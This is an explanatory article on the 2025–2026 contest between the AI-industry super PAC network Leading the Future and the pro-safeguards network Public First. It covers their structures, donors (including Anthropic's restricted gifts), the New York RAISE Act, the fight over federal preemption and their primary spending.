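# Public First and Leading the Future: the AI super PAC contest of 2025–2026

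## How the two networks were formed and what they disagree about (August 2025 to January 2026)

Leading the Future and Public First are rival networks of political committees that spent money on the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 to influence artificial intelligence policy. Investors and executives from the AI industry launched Leading the Future in August 2025, with more than $100 million in pledges, to elect candidates who favor light regulation. Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, former members of Congress from opposite parties, founded the smaller Public First about three months later to back candidates who want safeguards on AI.

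At that point Congress had passed no general law on AI. Some states had begun to write their own, and California and New York were furthest along with laws on the most powerful models. The two networks disagree mostly about whether Congress should override the state laws, which is called preemption, and what it would have to put in their place.

### Super PACs, nonprofits and the crypto precedent

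Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* gives the usual definition of a super PAC: a political committee that may raise unlimited money from individuals, unions and corporations but may not give any of it to candidates. A super PAC spends the money on independent expenditures, chiefly ads for or against a candidate, which it may not coordinate with a campaign. It reports this spending and the names of its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). A 501(c)(4), named for a section of the tax code, is a nonprofit that may do some election work as long as this is not its primary activity. It does not have to name its donors publicly.

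A network with both a super PAC and a nonprofit can divide the work. Leading the Future's launch release, reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), assigned independent expenditures to the super PACs and left policy development, scorecards on legislators and grassroots campaigning to the nonprofits. A less advertised benefit is that a 501(c)(4) can give money to a super PAC, and the FEC filing then shows the nonprofit's name instead of its donors' names. Reporters call such spending dark money. Both AI networks have a nonprofit, so both have this option. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) noted that federal election law does not require Public First's nonprofit to report its donors publicly.

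Leading the Future's founders modeled it on Fairshake, the super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry funded in the 2024 elections. As the blogger danieleth explained in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, Fairshake's method is to buy ads for politicians who side with the industry and against those who don't, without mentioning crypto. The ads instead praise or attack candidates over health care, inflation or whatever else local voters care about. The strategy doesn't depend on winning voters over to crypto. It aims to show other politicians, in both parties, that voting against the industry might hurt their election chances and voting with it might help them. This requires a fund large enough to frighten politicians, though it can target only a few of them.

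Fairshake built its reputation in two races. It helped unseat Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat and crypto skeptic who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, and it spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, which she lost, according to *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million...* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). It is hard to say how much the money affected these results, since Brown was running in a state that Donald Trump carried comfortably that year. But the method works if legislators believe the money can defeat them. Adam Billen of Encode AI, a small pro-regulation advocacy group, said in *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026) that the crypto campaign had "scared all Democrats into submission".

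### Leading the Future

Leading the Future drew on Fairshake's people and donors as well as its method. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, one of Fairshake's largest donors, became a founding backer. Josh Vlasto, a spokesman and media strategist for Fairshake, became one of the new network's two leaders. He had earlier been press secretary to Chuck Schumer, now the Democratic leader in the Senate, and chief of staff to Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York. The other leader, Zac Moffatt, founded Targeted Victory, a consulting firm whose clients include the Republican National Committee.

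The launch became public on 25 August 2025. Besides Andreessen Horowitz, the supporters listed in the release included OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investor Ron Conway, Joe Lonsdale, co-founder of the data analytics company Palantir, and the AI company Perplexity. The more than $100 million in funding had been committed but not yet received. Work was to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, where legislators were drafting AI bills, and to spread across the country during 2026.

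Leading the Future said it would oppose policies that "stifle innovation, enable China to gain global AI superiority" or slow the arrival of AI's benefits, as well as the people who supported such policies. Moffatt and Vlasto told the Wall Street Journal that a "vast force" was trying to slow AI down and to "erect a patchwork of regulation", and they called their own network the "counterforce". No opposing super PAC existed in August, so they presumably meant the looser collection of AI safety groups and their donors. They also planned to operate beyond one election. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the group's website gave its ultimate goal as "enduring infrastructure" that would keep AI leadership at the center of US politics.

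Two further super PACs divide the work by party, with Think Big supporting Democrats and American Mission supporting Republicans. The lead committee gave each of them $10 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to its FEC filing, as reported in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The nonprofit, Build American AI, followed the two super PACs in October 2025. Its purpose was to run issue ads for federal rather than state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen-Backed Super PAC Pours Millions Into Fighting State AI Regulations* reported that it soon opened a $10 million campaign for what its director, Nathan Leamer, called "a uniform national approach to AI".

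The network's policy positions mostly matched those of David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, who also wanted light regulation. Yet Trump's staff were angry that the founders had not consulted them before the launch and that a bipartisan fund might help Democrats win back seats in Congress. *White House Warns Silicon Valley Donors Over Bipartisan AI Super PAC* reports that a White House official told NBC News that a group run by "Schumer acolytes", clearly a reference to Vlasto, would not have the president's blessing, and that its donors "should think twice about getting on the wrong side of Trump world". Fairshake's strategy had been to fund allies in both parties, and Leading the Future could hardly abandon that approach to please one of them. But the dispute put its donors at some risk of losing favor with an administration whose AI policy they liked.

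### Public First

Carson and Stewart announced Public First in late November 2025, most likely on Tuesday the 25th. A news digest from the Institute for Family Studies places the announcement on a Tuesday, but *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* puts the launch in mid-November. Some accounts give December dates, probably because the network's bipartisan super PAC registered that month. Citation Needed, a project that tracks political money, gives the registration date as 12 December.

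Carson came to the project from AI policy. He served two terms in the House as a Democrat for eastern Oklahoma, later worked at the Department of Defense, and then ran the University of Tulsa. While there, he helped found Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that works on AI and the public interest, and in May 2025 he left the university to run it full time. Roll Call's *Brad Carson's latest role puts him in the fight over AI* (2026) describes his agenda as addressing both near-term harms, above all to children, and the longer-term fear that people will lose control of AI systems whose goals do not match their own. Carson argues that the two are connected, because if AI damages democratic institutions and people's ability to think clearly, those institutions will be less able to deal with the larger danger. Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, made the project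 bipartisan.

They said they started Public First in response to Leading the Future. Slashdot's *Two Former US Congressmen Announce Fundraising for Candidates Supporting AI Regulation* quotes, via The Hill, a press release saying the money would go to candidates who would stand up to people trying to "buy their way out of sensible AI regulation". Carson's explanation was more tactical. He said the crypto industry had met no organized opposition in 2024, and Public First would be the "countervailing voice" missing from that fight. The goal was $50 million, half of what Leading the Future had announced, though danieleth, citing the New York Times, gave the planned range as $50 million to $100 million.

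Public First is structured much like Leading the Future. According to Citation Needed's *Public First*, Carson leads the super PAC for Democrats and Stewart leads the super PAC for Republicans.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Lead or bipartisan super PAC | Leading the Future | Public First PAC |
| Super PAC for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Super PAC for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
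| 501(c)(4) nonprofit | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Leaders | Zac Moffatt, Josh Vlasto | Brad Carson, Chris Stewart |

### One national standard, or the states

Leading the Future argues that AI is a national industry in a race with China, and that if every state writes its own rules, developers will face a "patchwork" of conflicting duties that slows them down and falls hardest on small companies without large legal departments. It wants Congress to set one standard that overrides state rules. Two of the network's patrons, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI, had already supported a blunter measure, a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in a budget bill the House passed in 2025, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. The Senate removed the moratorium after members of both parties objected. In December Trump issued an executive order directing federal agencies to sue states with certain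 AI laws or withhold funds from them. The order binds the agencies but does not repeal any state's law. A lasting override needs an act of Congress, which is a large part of why both networks cared so much about who would sit there in 2027.

Public First's founders wanted transparency from AI developers, safeguards against harm, and limits on the export of advanced chips. Carson told Roll Call that he and Stewart would support candidates "who believe we shouldn't sell our best chips to China" and who want "reasonable guardrails" on AI. Leading the Future also appealed to the rivalry with China, warning that regulation would give China the lead.

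Carson had set out his view on preemption before Public First existed. In *A New Section 230*, Carson (2025) compared preemption to the 1996 provision that shields internet platforms from liability for what their users post. He argued that the provision had let social media companies escape accountability and that a preemption law would do the same for AI companies, giving them broad immunity "with minimal safeguards and potentially no end date in sight". A federal law would address much of this complaint if it included strong safeguards of its own, but not if it only overrode state laws.

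Leading the Future did not campaign against all regulation. Vlasto said in May 2026 that the candidates it supported would pass a "strong and smart national regulatory framework", and the three Democrats the group had just endorsed had all said that AI needs regulating, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Hardly anyone in this fight openly opposed a national standard. Even Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember whom Leading the Future chose as its first target, said that the best version of his own bill would be a federal one, though he also said that "the optimal version is one that exists", according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*.

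That remark is closer to the real disagreement than the slogans are. Supporters of state laws expected Congress to keep doing nothing, and they did not want to give up existing rules for a promise. Their opponents thought the state laws were themselves harmful. Vlasto's phrase "strong and smart" does not commit anyone to a particular duty, since it could describe a law with audits and fines or one with a disclosure form.

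### The RAISE Act

The argument first became specific over New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Bores wrote with state senator Andrew Gounardes. The bill dealt with catastrophic harm from the most advanced models. Bores defined such harm as more than a hundred deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The bill required large developers to run safety checks and publish the results. Bores dropped some of the demands the industry disliked most, including outside audits, before the legislature passed the bill by a wide margin in June 2025.

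Leading the Future attacked the bill anyway. In November the group called it "a clear example of the patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would hold the country back. In December it argued in ads in Bores's district that the bill would crush innovation, cost New York jobs and "fail to keep people safe". The last charge is hard to reconcile with the others without an explanation of how such a strict bill could also be too weak to protect people. Its inclusion suggests that the group knew safety was popular.

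The same week those ads appeared, Governor Kathy Hochul sent the legislature a rewrite of the bill that followed California's SB 53 almost word for word, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). SB 53 is a transparency law that requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols and report safety incidents. AI companies had been urging this change. Hochul's draft removed the requirement for detailed standards that would reasonably reduce the risk of harm, and the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Losing the ban was more serious, because it would have let the state keep a dangerous model off the market. Under Hochul's draft, a developer could release such a model after describing the danger and its plans for handling it.

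In the last days of bargaining, the sponsors recovered some of what they had lost, and Hochul signed the bill on 19 December. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that companies must disclose a safety incident within 72 hours of establishing that one has occurred and must draw up plans for assessing risk. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the law creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. An amendment putting the agreement into statute was signed in March 2026, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. It also defines large developers by revenue instead of computing power, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

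The two leading states ended up with nearly the same law, which answers part of the patchwork complaint. New York may also recognize a federal rule as equivalent to its own, in which case a company that meets the federal rule has met the state's (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Some of the industry softened in response. The American Innovators Network, a separate lobby group that Andreessen Horowitz also backs, said in its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* that it shared the law's intent and appreciated Hochul's changes, though it still worried about a patchwork for small developers. Vlasto conceded less, saying in early 2026 that the December ads were there to show why Bores's policy was "so out of whack".

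### Public opinion against money

Public First launched after Leading the Future and with a smaller fundraising goal. Carson acknowledged that the money mattered. "We understand that people will be scared of a Death Star of $100 million," he said. But he thought voters were on his side. He cited polls at the launch and told Roll Call that growing worry, especially about jobs and children's safety, would eventually push Congress to act.

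Voters were not fond of crypto either, and Fairshake still won. danieleth made the fullest attempt to explain how a second fund could change the outcome for AI. When all the money is on one side of an issue and the voters are on the other, a politician has to weigh them against each other. Money on both sides makes the choice easy, because a politician who sides with the voters has funded support against the ads. The second fund doesn't need to match the first, because early spending, which tells voters who a candidate is, does more than the fifth week of the same ad. Half the money should therefore buy more than half the effect. A public fight between two large funds also makes people notice AI, which makes them more likely to vote on it.

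The polls do lean the way Carson said, though some deserve less weight than others. An advocacy group for AI safeguards published one of the most lopsided results in its launch release, Content Engine's *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards*. Likely voters preferred safeguards for consumers and children to letting AI companies "operate without restrictions" by 81 percent to 10. The wording favored the first option. Leading the Future did not argue that AI companies should operate without any restrictions, and the question left out the choice actually in dispute, between state rules and a single set of federal rules.

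Figures from the Pew Research Center, which has no side in the contest, are less dramatic but more useful. The American Prospect reports that 16 percent of people expect AI to have a positive effect on society over the next twenty years, while 40 percent expect a negative one. Nearly 60 percent do not trust companies to develop AI safely, and 67 percent believe the government will do nothing meaningful to regulate it. The last figure does not measure support for regulation, and people who expect no meaningful action could as easily give up on the issue as vote on it.

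None of these numbers measures how many people would change their vote over AI, and the Fairshake method is designed for the case where few would. If the ads are about immigration or the cost of living, they don't depend on what voters think of AI. Bores thought the comparison with crypto failed here because people outside the industry did not think about crypto, whereas "everybody is thinking about AI". Carson's network was less willing to assume that voters would have AI in mind. By February 2026 Public First Action was asking candidates to state their positions on AI, and it told Axios that it wanted the subject to become a standard campaign topic (*Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate*, 2026).

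## Who paid, and how the press described the two sides (February to July 2026)

Carson was counting on public opinion, but he also needed money for ads. By early 2026 both networks were announcing large fundraising totals. Neither total matches the network's FEC filings, and nobody outside the networks can check the portion held by their nonprofits.

| Date | Network | What it claimed | What FEC filings showed |
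|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Leading the Future | More than $100 million pledged | Nothing yet |
| January 2026 | Leading the Future | $125 million raised | $50.8 million raised in 2025 |
| February 2026 | Public First | Nearly $50 million raised | $50,000 from Public First Action to a super PAC (filings available until mid-April) |
| April 2026 | Leading the Future | More than $140 million raised | $75.8 million raised by 31 March |
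| June 2026 | Public First | More than $80 million raised | $24.3 million from Public First Action to its super PACs (filings available in early November) |

The last column shows what donors gave to Leading the Future's super PACs, but for Public First it shows only what the nonprofit passed on to its super PACs. The nonprofit could keep the rest of its money or spend it on its own campaigns.

### Leading the Future's donors

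The $125 million covered both the super PACs and the nonprofits, according to NOTUS, and the network said it had $70 million of it left at the start of 2026. Bloomberg's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) put the super PACs' share at $50.8 million raised and $49.6 million left. The $125 million most likely included pledges that donors had not yet paid. Otherwise, the network would have spent $55 million in about four months, but the super PACs had spent less than $2 million, and Build American AI's announced ad campaign was for $10 million.

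Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, reported that Greg and Anna Brockman had given $25 million, half of a $50 million commitment, which is why some accounts credit the couple with $50 million and others with $25 million. The second half never appeared in the filings. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reported that Brockman told OpenAI staff in October he had no plans to give it.

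The filings settle most of the other disagreements about who gave what. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for the last months of 2025 lists $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz's management company, $12.5 million from each of the Brockmans and $100,000 from Perplexity. The super PAC's report for the next quarter adds a second $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz, dated 11 February 2026. Ron Conway gave $500,000 to Think Big, and a company of Joe Lonsdale's gave $250,000 to American Mission. Andreessen Horowitz supplied about two thirds of the $75.8 million and the Brockmans a third. Everyone else named at the launch gave about 1 percent between them.

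Several published totals are higher because they count the firm's money twice. The filings list each Andreessen Horowitz gift once as a payment from the company and again as $12.5 million from each of its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, marked as a "partnership attribution". Adding every line turns $50 million into $100 million. Campaign Legal Center (2026), a group that advocates stricter campaign finance rules, did this in a legal complaint, and Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, appears to have done the same. Both arrived at about $125 million, which happens to match the total the network had claimed in January, so the mistake was easy to miss. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* avoids the mistake and lists $25 million each for Andreessen and Horowitz. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page that was still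 current after the election, has the same donor figures, though its network total of $80.8 million includes $5 million that the lead super PAC had moved to Think Big.

New money almost stopped coming in after February. The lead super PAC had raised $75.5 million by the end of March and $75.8 million by the end of June, and interest on its cash could explain the increase. The network did not need more money to keep going, since Axios reported that the lead super PAC still had $31.5 million.

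### Public First's donors

Much less is known about Public First's money. Carson told the New York Times in February that the group had raised nearly $50 million, and Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reported a new goal of $75 million. In June the group said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in ten days, and its organizers credited a backlash against Leading the Future's spending. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* reported that the AI company Anthropic, the only donor the group had disclosed, had given nothing since its first $20 million. About $60 million of the claimed total therefore came from donors the public cannot identify.

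Some of the money reached the super PACs. Koltai reported that filings by early November showed Public First Action had sent $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values and $1 million to Public First PAC.

The super PACs also took money directly from individuals, whose names are in the filings. The largest donor was Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million on 4 May. Citation Needed lists four more large gifts from Anthropic employees, with $999,900 from Peter Lofgren, $500,000 from Shauna Kravec, $400,000 from Jan Leike and $250,000 from Nicholas Joseph. All four are dated between 8 and 11 June, about two weeks before the New York primary in which the network was backing Alex Bores. Public First PAC raised $3.4 million that quarter, much of it from Anthropic staff, and sent $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy, which was paying for the Bores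 ads.

### Anthropic's $40 million

Anthropic makes the Claude models and is OpenAI's main competitor. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. On 12 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced it was giving $20 million to Public First Action to "support public education about AI" and promote safeguards. The company complained that "vast resources" had gone to political organizations on the other side, and said Public First Action was "working to fill that gap". The announcement did not mention any limit on how the nonprofit could use the money.

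Reporters took Anthropic's gift to Public First Action for election money. Bloomberg's headline was *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), and Semafor's was *Anthropic donates to super PAC focused on AI safety* (2026). Digital Journal and Futurism also called Public First Action a super PAC, which it is not. A longer version of Bloomberg's story in The Spokesman-Review described the group's first ads, which supported Senator Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee and, through the group's Republican super PAC, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. A reader who saw the gift and the ads in one article would naturally assume that the gift paid for the ads.

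In April a reporter at Transformer, a publication about AI policy, asked Anthropic whether the gift complied with the laws that bar government contractors from making political contributions. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections". Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* noted that neither the company nor Public First Action had disclosed the restriction before, although prominent articles, and Transformer too, had assumed the opposite over the previous two months.

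The answer did not explain who had funded the $3.48 million that Public First's super PACs had spent by then. Available filings showed only $50,000 of the super PACs' funding coming from the nonprofit. Transformer asked whether Carson's "nearly $50 million" belonged to the nonprofit or to the super PACs, and how much of it could go to elections. A spokesperson for the group, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, did not say.

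The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reported Amodei's personal gift on 16 July, after the quarterly filings came out. Anthropic's restriction did not apply to his gift, so the super PAC could spend the money on campaigns.

Five days later Anthropic (2026) gave Public First Action another $20 million, and this time it stated the restriction in the announcement. Public First Action could not use either gift to influence the election of "any candidate for federal, state, or local office". This restriction was broader than the one in the April statement, which covered only federal elections and so would have allowed ads to help Blackburn become governor. Anthropic said it wanted the money to raise "the salience of this urgent policy debate".

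### What restricted money can buy

The nonprofit Public First Action ran ads that said "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and told viewers to call him and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards". Transformer explained that such an ad does not necessarily count as political activity under the tax rules, because it does not tell anyone how to vote. NOTUS reported that if these "issue ads" avoid phrases such as "vote for", "elect" or "defeat", the nonprofit only has to file an annual form with the tax authorities showing how much it raised in total.

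For Gottheimer, this ad differs little from a campaign ad. Voters hear him praised and hear why, and he learns that supporting AI safeguards brings free advertising. The group can't use restricted money to run the same ad with "re-elect" in it, to fund a super PAC that will, or to pay for the kind of attack ads that made Fairshake feared. The group doesn't have to report which gifts pay for which ads, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's money paid for the Gottheimer ad.

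Restricted money can also help with elections indirectly. If Anthropic pays for public education, other donors' money is free for campaigns. A larger budget also raises the legal limit on a 501(c)(4)'s election work, which lawyers usually read as less than half of its spending. On that reading, if Public First Action spent Anthropic's whole $40 million on education, it could spend almost another $40 million from other donors on elections, well above the $24.3 million it gave its super PACs. The restriction therefore limits how Anthropic's money is used more than it limits what Public First can do, provided Public First has other donors.

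Transformer wrote that the confusion probably helped Public First, because a group that seemed to have Anthropic's wealth behind it could attract other donors and reassure politicians who wanted to support regulation. Leading the Future's strategy also relied on what politicians believed about its money, so neither network had much reason to correct a reporter who overestimated its funds.

### Hidden payments and hidden donors

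On 5 May 2026, Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the FEC against Think Big and American Mission about the companies they paid. Super PACs must report who receives their money, and Think Big had reported paying 96.8 percent of its money to one company, Lantern Production Consultants LLC. American Mission had paid 94.4 percent to another, Summit Ridge Media Group LLC. Both companies were formed on 30 October 2025, listed mail centers in Nevada as their addresses, and had no website. Together they had received more than $10.5 million.

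A super PAC may hire a single contractor that then pays others. Campaign Legal Center argued that these two companies were extensions of the super PACs rather than real contractors, so the super PACs should have named the firms that did the work. Its evidence is circumstantial but fairly strong. American Mission's payments to Summit Ridge covered television ads, text messages, website services and banking fees, an unusual charge from a media company. The only other customer that Campaign Legal Center could find for Summit Ridge was American Mission's Florida affiliate. Without the names of the real vendors, it is harder to check whether a supposedly independent group shares consultants with a candidate's campaign.

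Birnbaum (2026) reported in *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* that the super PACs denied wrongdoing and said they had complied with the law. Birnbaum added that critics had also faulted Public First for disclosing so little about its donors.

That criticism is fair, and Public First's reply was thin. Carson told CNBC that the group had received donations from employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X. He gave no names or amounts, and his answer can't account for $60 million. Build American AI also keeps its donors secret. But Leading the Future's super PACs got nearly all of their money from donors they had to name. Public First's got most of theirs from a nonprofit that names almost nobody, which is awkward for a group that wants more transparency from AI companies.

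### OpenAI against Anthropic

The press most often described the contest as a fight between two companies. Semafor wrote that Anthropic's gift was "setting up a fight with rival and top political spender OpenAI". An NPR story, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, had a section headed "Corporate rivals fund opposing super PACs". It quoted Molly White, the researcher who runs Citation Needed, as saying the antagonism "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". After the New York primary, Fortune (2026) wrote of "the two AI companies that had just spent $27 million" on the race. The winner, Micah Lasher, promised not to take cues from either company.

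Neither company paid for the New York ads in the way Fortune suggested. OpenAI's president and Anthropic's chief executive did fund opposite sides, and their companies compete for the same customers and disagree about regulation. But Anthropic had barred its money from elections, and OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on 1 June, said that the company had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign and that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". It described the Brockmans' support for Leading the Future as personal and did not mention nonprofits such as Build American AI.

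This version also omits the biggest donor, Andreessen Horowitz, which gave twice as much as the Brockmans and has many AI investments to protect besides its stake in OpenAI. OpenAI's staff were also divided. Fearn reported that seven employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a separate super PAC founded partly to counter the network their president was funding. One of them, the research engineer Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave $200,000 of that and another $200,000 to a super PAC supporting Bores.

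Still, OpenAI could not fully separate itself from the spending by calling it personal, because the donor was its president. By October, OpenAI's executives were calling more loudly for federal safety rules while Leading the Future spent millions on candidates who opposed restrictions, as Rozen (2026) described that month in *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*. This could be hypocrisy or evidence that the network didn't represent the company, and the filings can't show which.

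### Industry against safety, or one industry

Other reporters described the two sides mainly by their policies. Bloomberg's February story set "AI safety advocates" against a "billionaire-backed" super PAC, and Axios regularly wrote of a "pro-AI" super PAC and an "AI safeguards group". These labels indicate what the candidates on each side were likely to support, which the company rivalry does not. They also make Public First sound poorer and more independent of the industry than it was. "Pro-AI" implies that the other side opposes AI, even though it includes people who build AI for a living.

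CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) was more careful, calling the differences "far more nuanced than 'pro' or 'anti' regulation". By July Vlasto was citing Leading the Future's support for the final, weaker form of New York's RAISE Act, and Carson accepted that federal law could override state laws if Congress passed a "comprehensive" one. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) had the most accurate February headline, since a "policy fight" is what the money could legally pay for. It also called Anthropic "an outlier in the industry", which conveys both the source of the money and why it went to the other side.

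Critics of money in politics saw less difference between the two networks. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) grouped the donors to both as "Big AI" and counted more than $180 million from them. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) likewise introduced the networks as the industry's money before explaining that they opposed each other. This is the best of the three descriptions of who gets to influence elections, because a few very rich people in one industry funded most of the visible spending on both sides, and many of their ads never mentioned AI.

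Leading the Future paid to defeat Bores and Public First to elect him, so adding the two sums together wrongly suggests a common purpose. For readers who want to know which laws the next Congress might pass, the difference between the networks matters more than their shared origin.

### Counterweight or paper tiger

The sharpest disagreement about Public First's strength came in April from Transformer. It argued that Anthropic's apparent backing had made the group look like "a credible counterweight" to Leading the Future, but that the restriction suggested "a paper tiger". This was a reasonable guess on the evidence available that week, but the next quarter's filings were evidence against it. Public First Action sent nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy between April and June, and by CNBC's count the network had spent $20 million by early July, compared with more than $24 million for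 its rival.

So Public First had money to spend on elections, but it came from donors other than Anthropic. Calling the group a "counterweight" was too generous if that meant equal reserves. At the end of June, its three super PACs together had about $2.1 million left, compared with $31.5 million in Leading the Future's main account. The nonprofit may have had much more, but Carson's claim was the only evidence politicians had when deciding whom to fear.

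### Whether Anthropic was buying rules that suit it

Citation Needed's page on Public First reports the suspicion that Anthropic was "pushing policies that would benefit its business". Anthropic had answered this in February, before most people raised it, writing that effective governance "means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less", and that transparency rules should apply only to the developers of the most powerful models. In July, it said that transparency was no longer enough and that governments should be able to fine developers and, ultimately, block a model that poses a serious risk of catastrophe.

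This is a good answer to one version of the charge, that a large company wants rules only large companies can afford. Small developers would be exempt, and a power to block dangerous models could be used against Anthropic's own. It is a weaker answer to another version, that a company that already tests its models and publishes the results would find such rules cheaper to follow than a competitor that does not, and would gain if the law forced everyone else to catch up. Anthropic also asked for tighter controls on chip exports and for action against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of someone else's. Both would hold back Chinese competitors, whether or not they improved national security.

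None of this proves that profit was the motive, and a policy can benefit both the public and the company proposing it. Leading the Future's donors had at least as much to gain from the light regulation they were paying to promote.

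## The primaries of 2026 and Meta's state campaigns

Both networks spent most of their money on primaries, a combined $50.7 million by Sledge's count. AI super PACs of every kind spent $79 million on House and Senate races over the whole cycle, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

### Why primaries

Most House seats are safe for one party, so whoever wins that party's primary goes to Congress. Primaries also draw fewer voters than general elections, and those voters can't use the party label to choose between candidates, so ads can have more influence. Texas had many open seats because several members were retiring and Republicans had redrawn the map. The Texas Tribune reported that American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican super PAC, concentrated on these seats. It paid for nearly half of the advertising for one candidate, Chris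 Gober. A super PAC would need far more money to get that share in a contested Senate race.

Primaries also suited networks that wanted allies in both parties, because helping one Republican beat another in a safe Republican seat does not lose the Democrats a seat in Congress. Focusing on primaries mostly avoided the White House's objection to a bipartisan fund, too.

Brian Roberts, a government professor at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Tribune that the AI groups' strategy was "to elect kindred spirits" by supporting people who already agreed with them.

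### Ads that left out AI

Koltai examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found that both networks often didn't mention AI. They also took different positions on Donald Trump for different audiences. Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic super PAC, told Utah voters that Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission called Gober a "MAGA warrior" in Texas. Public First's super PACs did much the same in Texas, with one ad for the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and another for the Democrat Colin Allred. None of the four ads mentioned AI.

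American Mission's ad for Jessica Steinmann, another Texas Republican, came a little closer to mentioning AI. It promised that she would "promote and advance American innovation", back the police and make life more affordable. On her website, Steinmann called for cutting regulation to keep the US ahead of China in AI.

Apart from Fairshake's example, Leading the Future had an obvious reason to keep quiet about AI, since most voters were skeptical of it and did not want data centers nearby. Public First's silence is harder to explain. In NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*, Carson said he would rather have $50 million and "85% of the public sentiment" than twice the money and 15 percent. If the public was that firmly on Public First's side, ads praising candidates for supporting AI safeguards should have been effective. The most likely explanation is that voters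 agreed with Public First about AI but cared more about Trump and the cost of living when choosing a candidate.

A candidate who wins with ads like these can't claim that voters chose a position on AI.

### Texas, North Carolina, Illinois and Utah

The table lists the spring races for which reporters or trackers published spending figures. Most of the Texas figures run only to mid-March, so later spending would raise some of them.

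| Seat | Candidate | Network | Reported support | Primary result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas 10th | Chris Gober (R) | Leading the Future | $991,000 | Won |
| Texas 19th | Tom Sell (R) | Leading the Future | $579,000 | Won in runoff |
| Texas 8th | Jessica Steinmann (R) | Leading the Future | $511,000 | Won |
| Texas 32nd | Jace Yarbrough (R) | Leading the Future | $130,000 | Won after his runoff opponent withdrew |
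| Texas 35th | Carlos De La Cruz (R) | Public First | $480,000 | Won in runoff |
| Texas 9th | Alex Mealer (R) | Public First | $234,000 | Won |
| Dallas area | Colin Allred (D) | Public First | $150,000 | Won in runoff |
| North Carolina 4th | Valerie Foushee (D) | Public First | $1.6 million | Won |
| North Carolina 1st | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Leading the Future | Six figures | Won |
| Illinois 8th | Melissa Bean (D) | Leading the Future | More than $1 million | Won |

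Most of the Texas figures come from the Tribune, and Gober's comes from the tracker *AI PAC Independent Expenditures*. Axios reported the Foushee figure, and Fox News reported those for Buckhout and Bean. Leading the Future also backed Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost in Illinois's 2nd District. It supported McAdams, who won the Democratic nomination in Utah, where Public First also spent money.

Some of these candidates looked strong before the spending began. Leading the Future stayed out of the first round of Sell's race, in which he won 40 percent of the vote, more than double any opponent's share. It then paid for ads and texts for the runoff.

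Public First's support for Mealer is stranger. Public First Action lists preserving states' authority over AI among its priorities, but Mealer told the Tribune that she wanted uniform national rules and hoped to help write Trump's AI framework into law. That framework calls for Congress to override state laws that are too burdensome. On preemption, at least, she sounded more like a Leading the Future candidate. Public First may have had other reasons to back her, but the choice shows that an endorsement could reveal little about a candidate's view of the main dispute.

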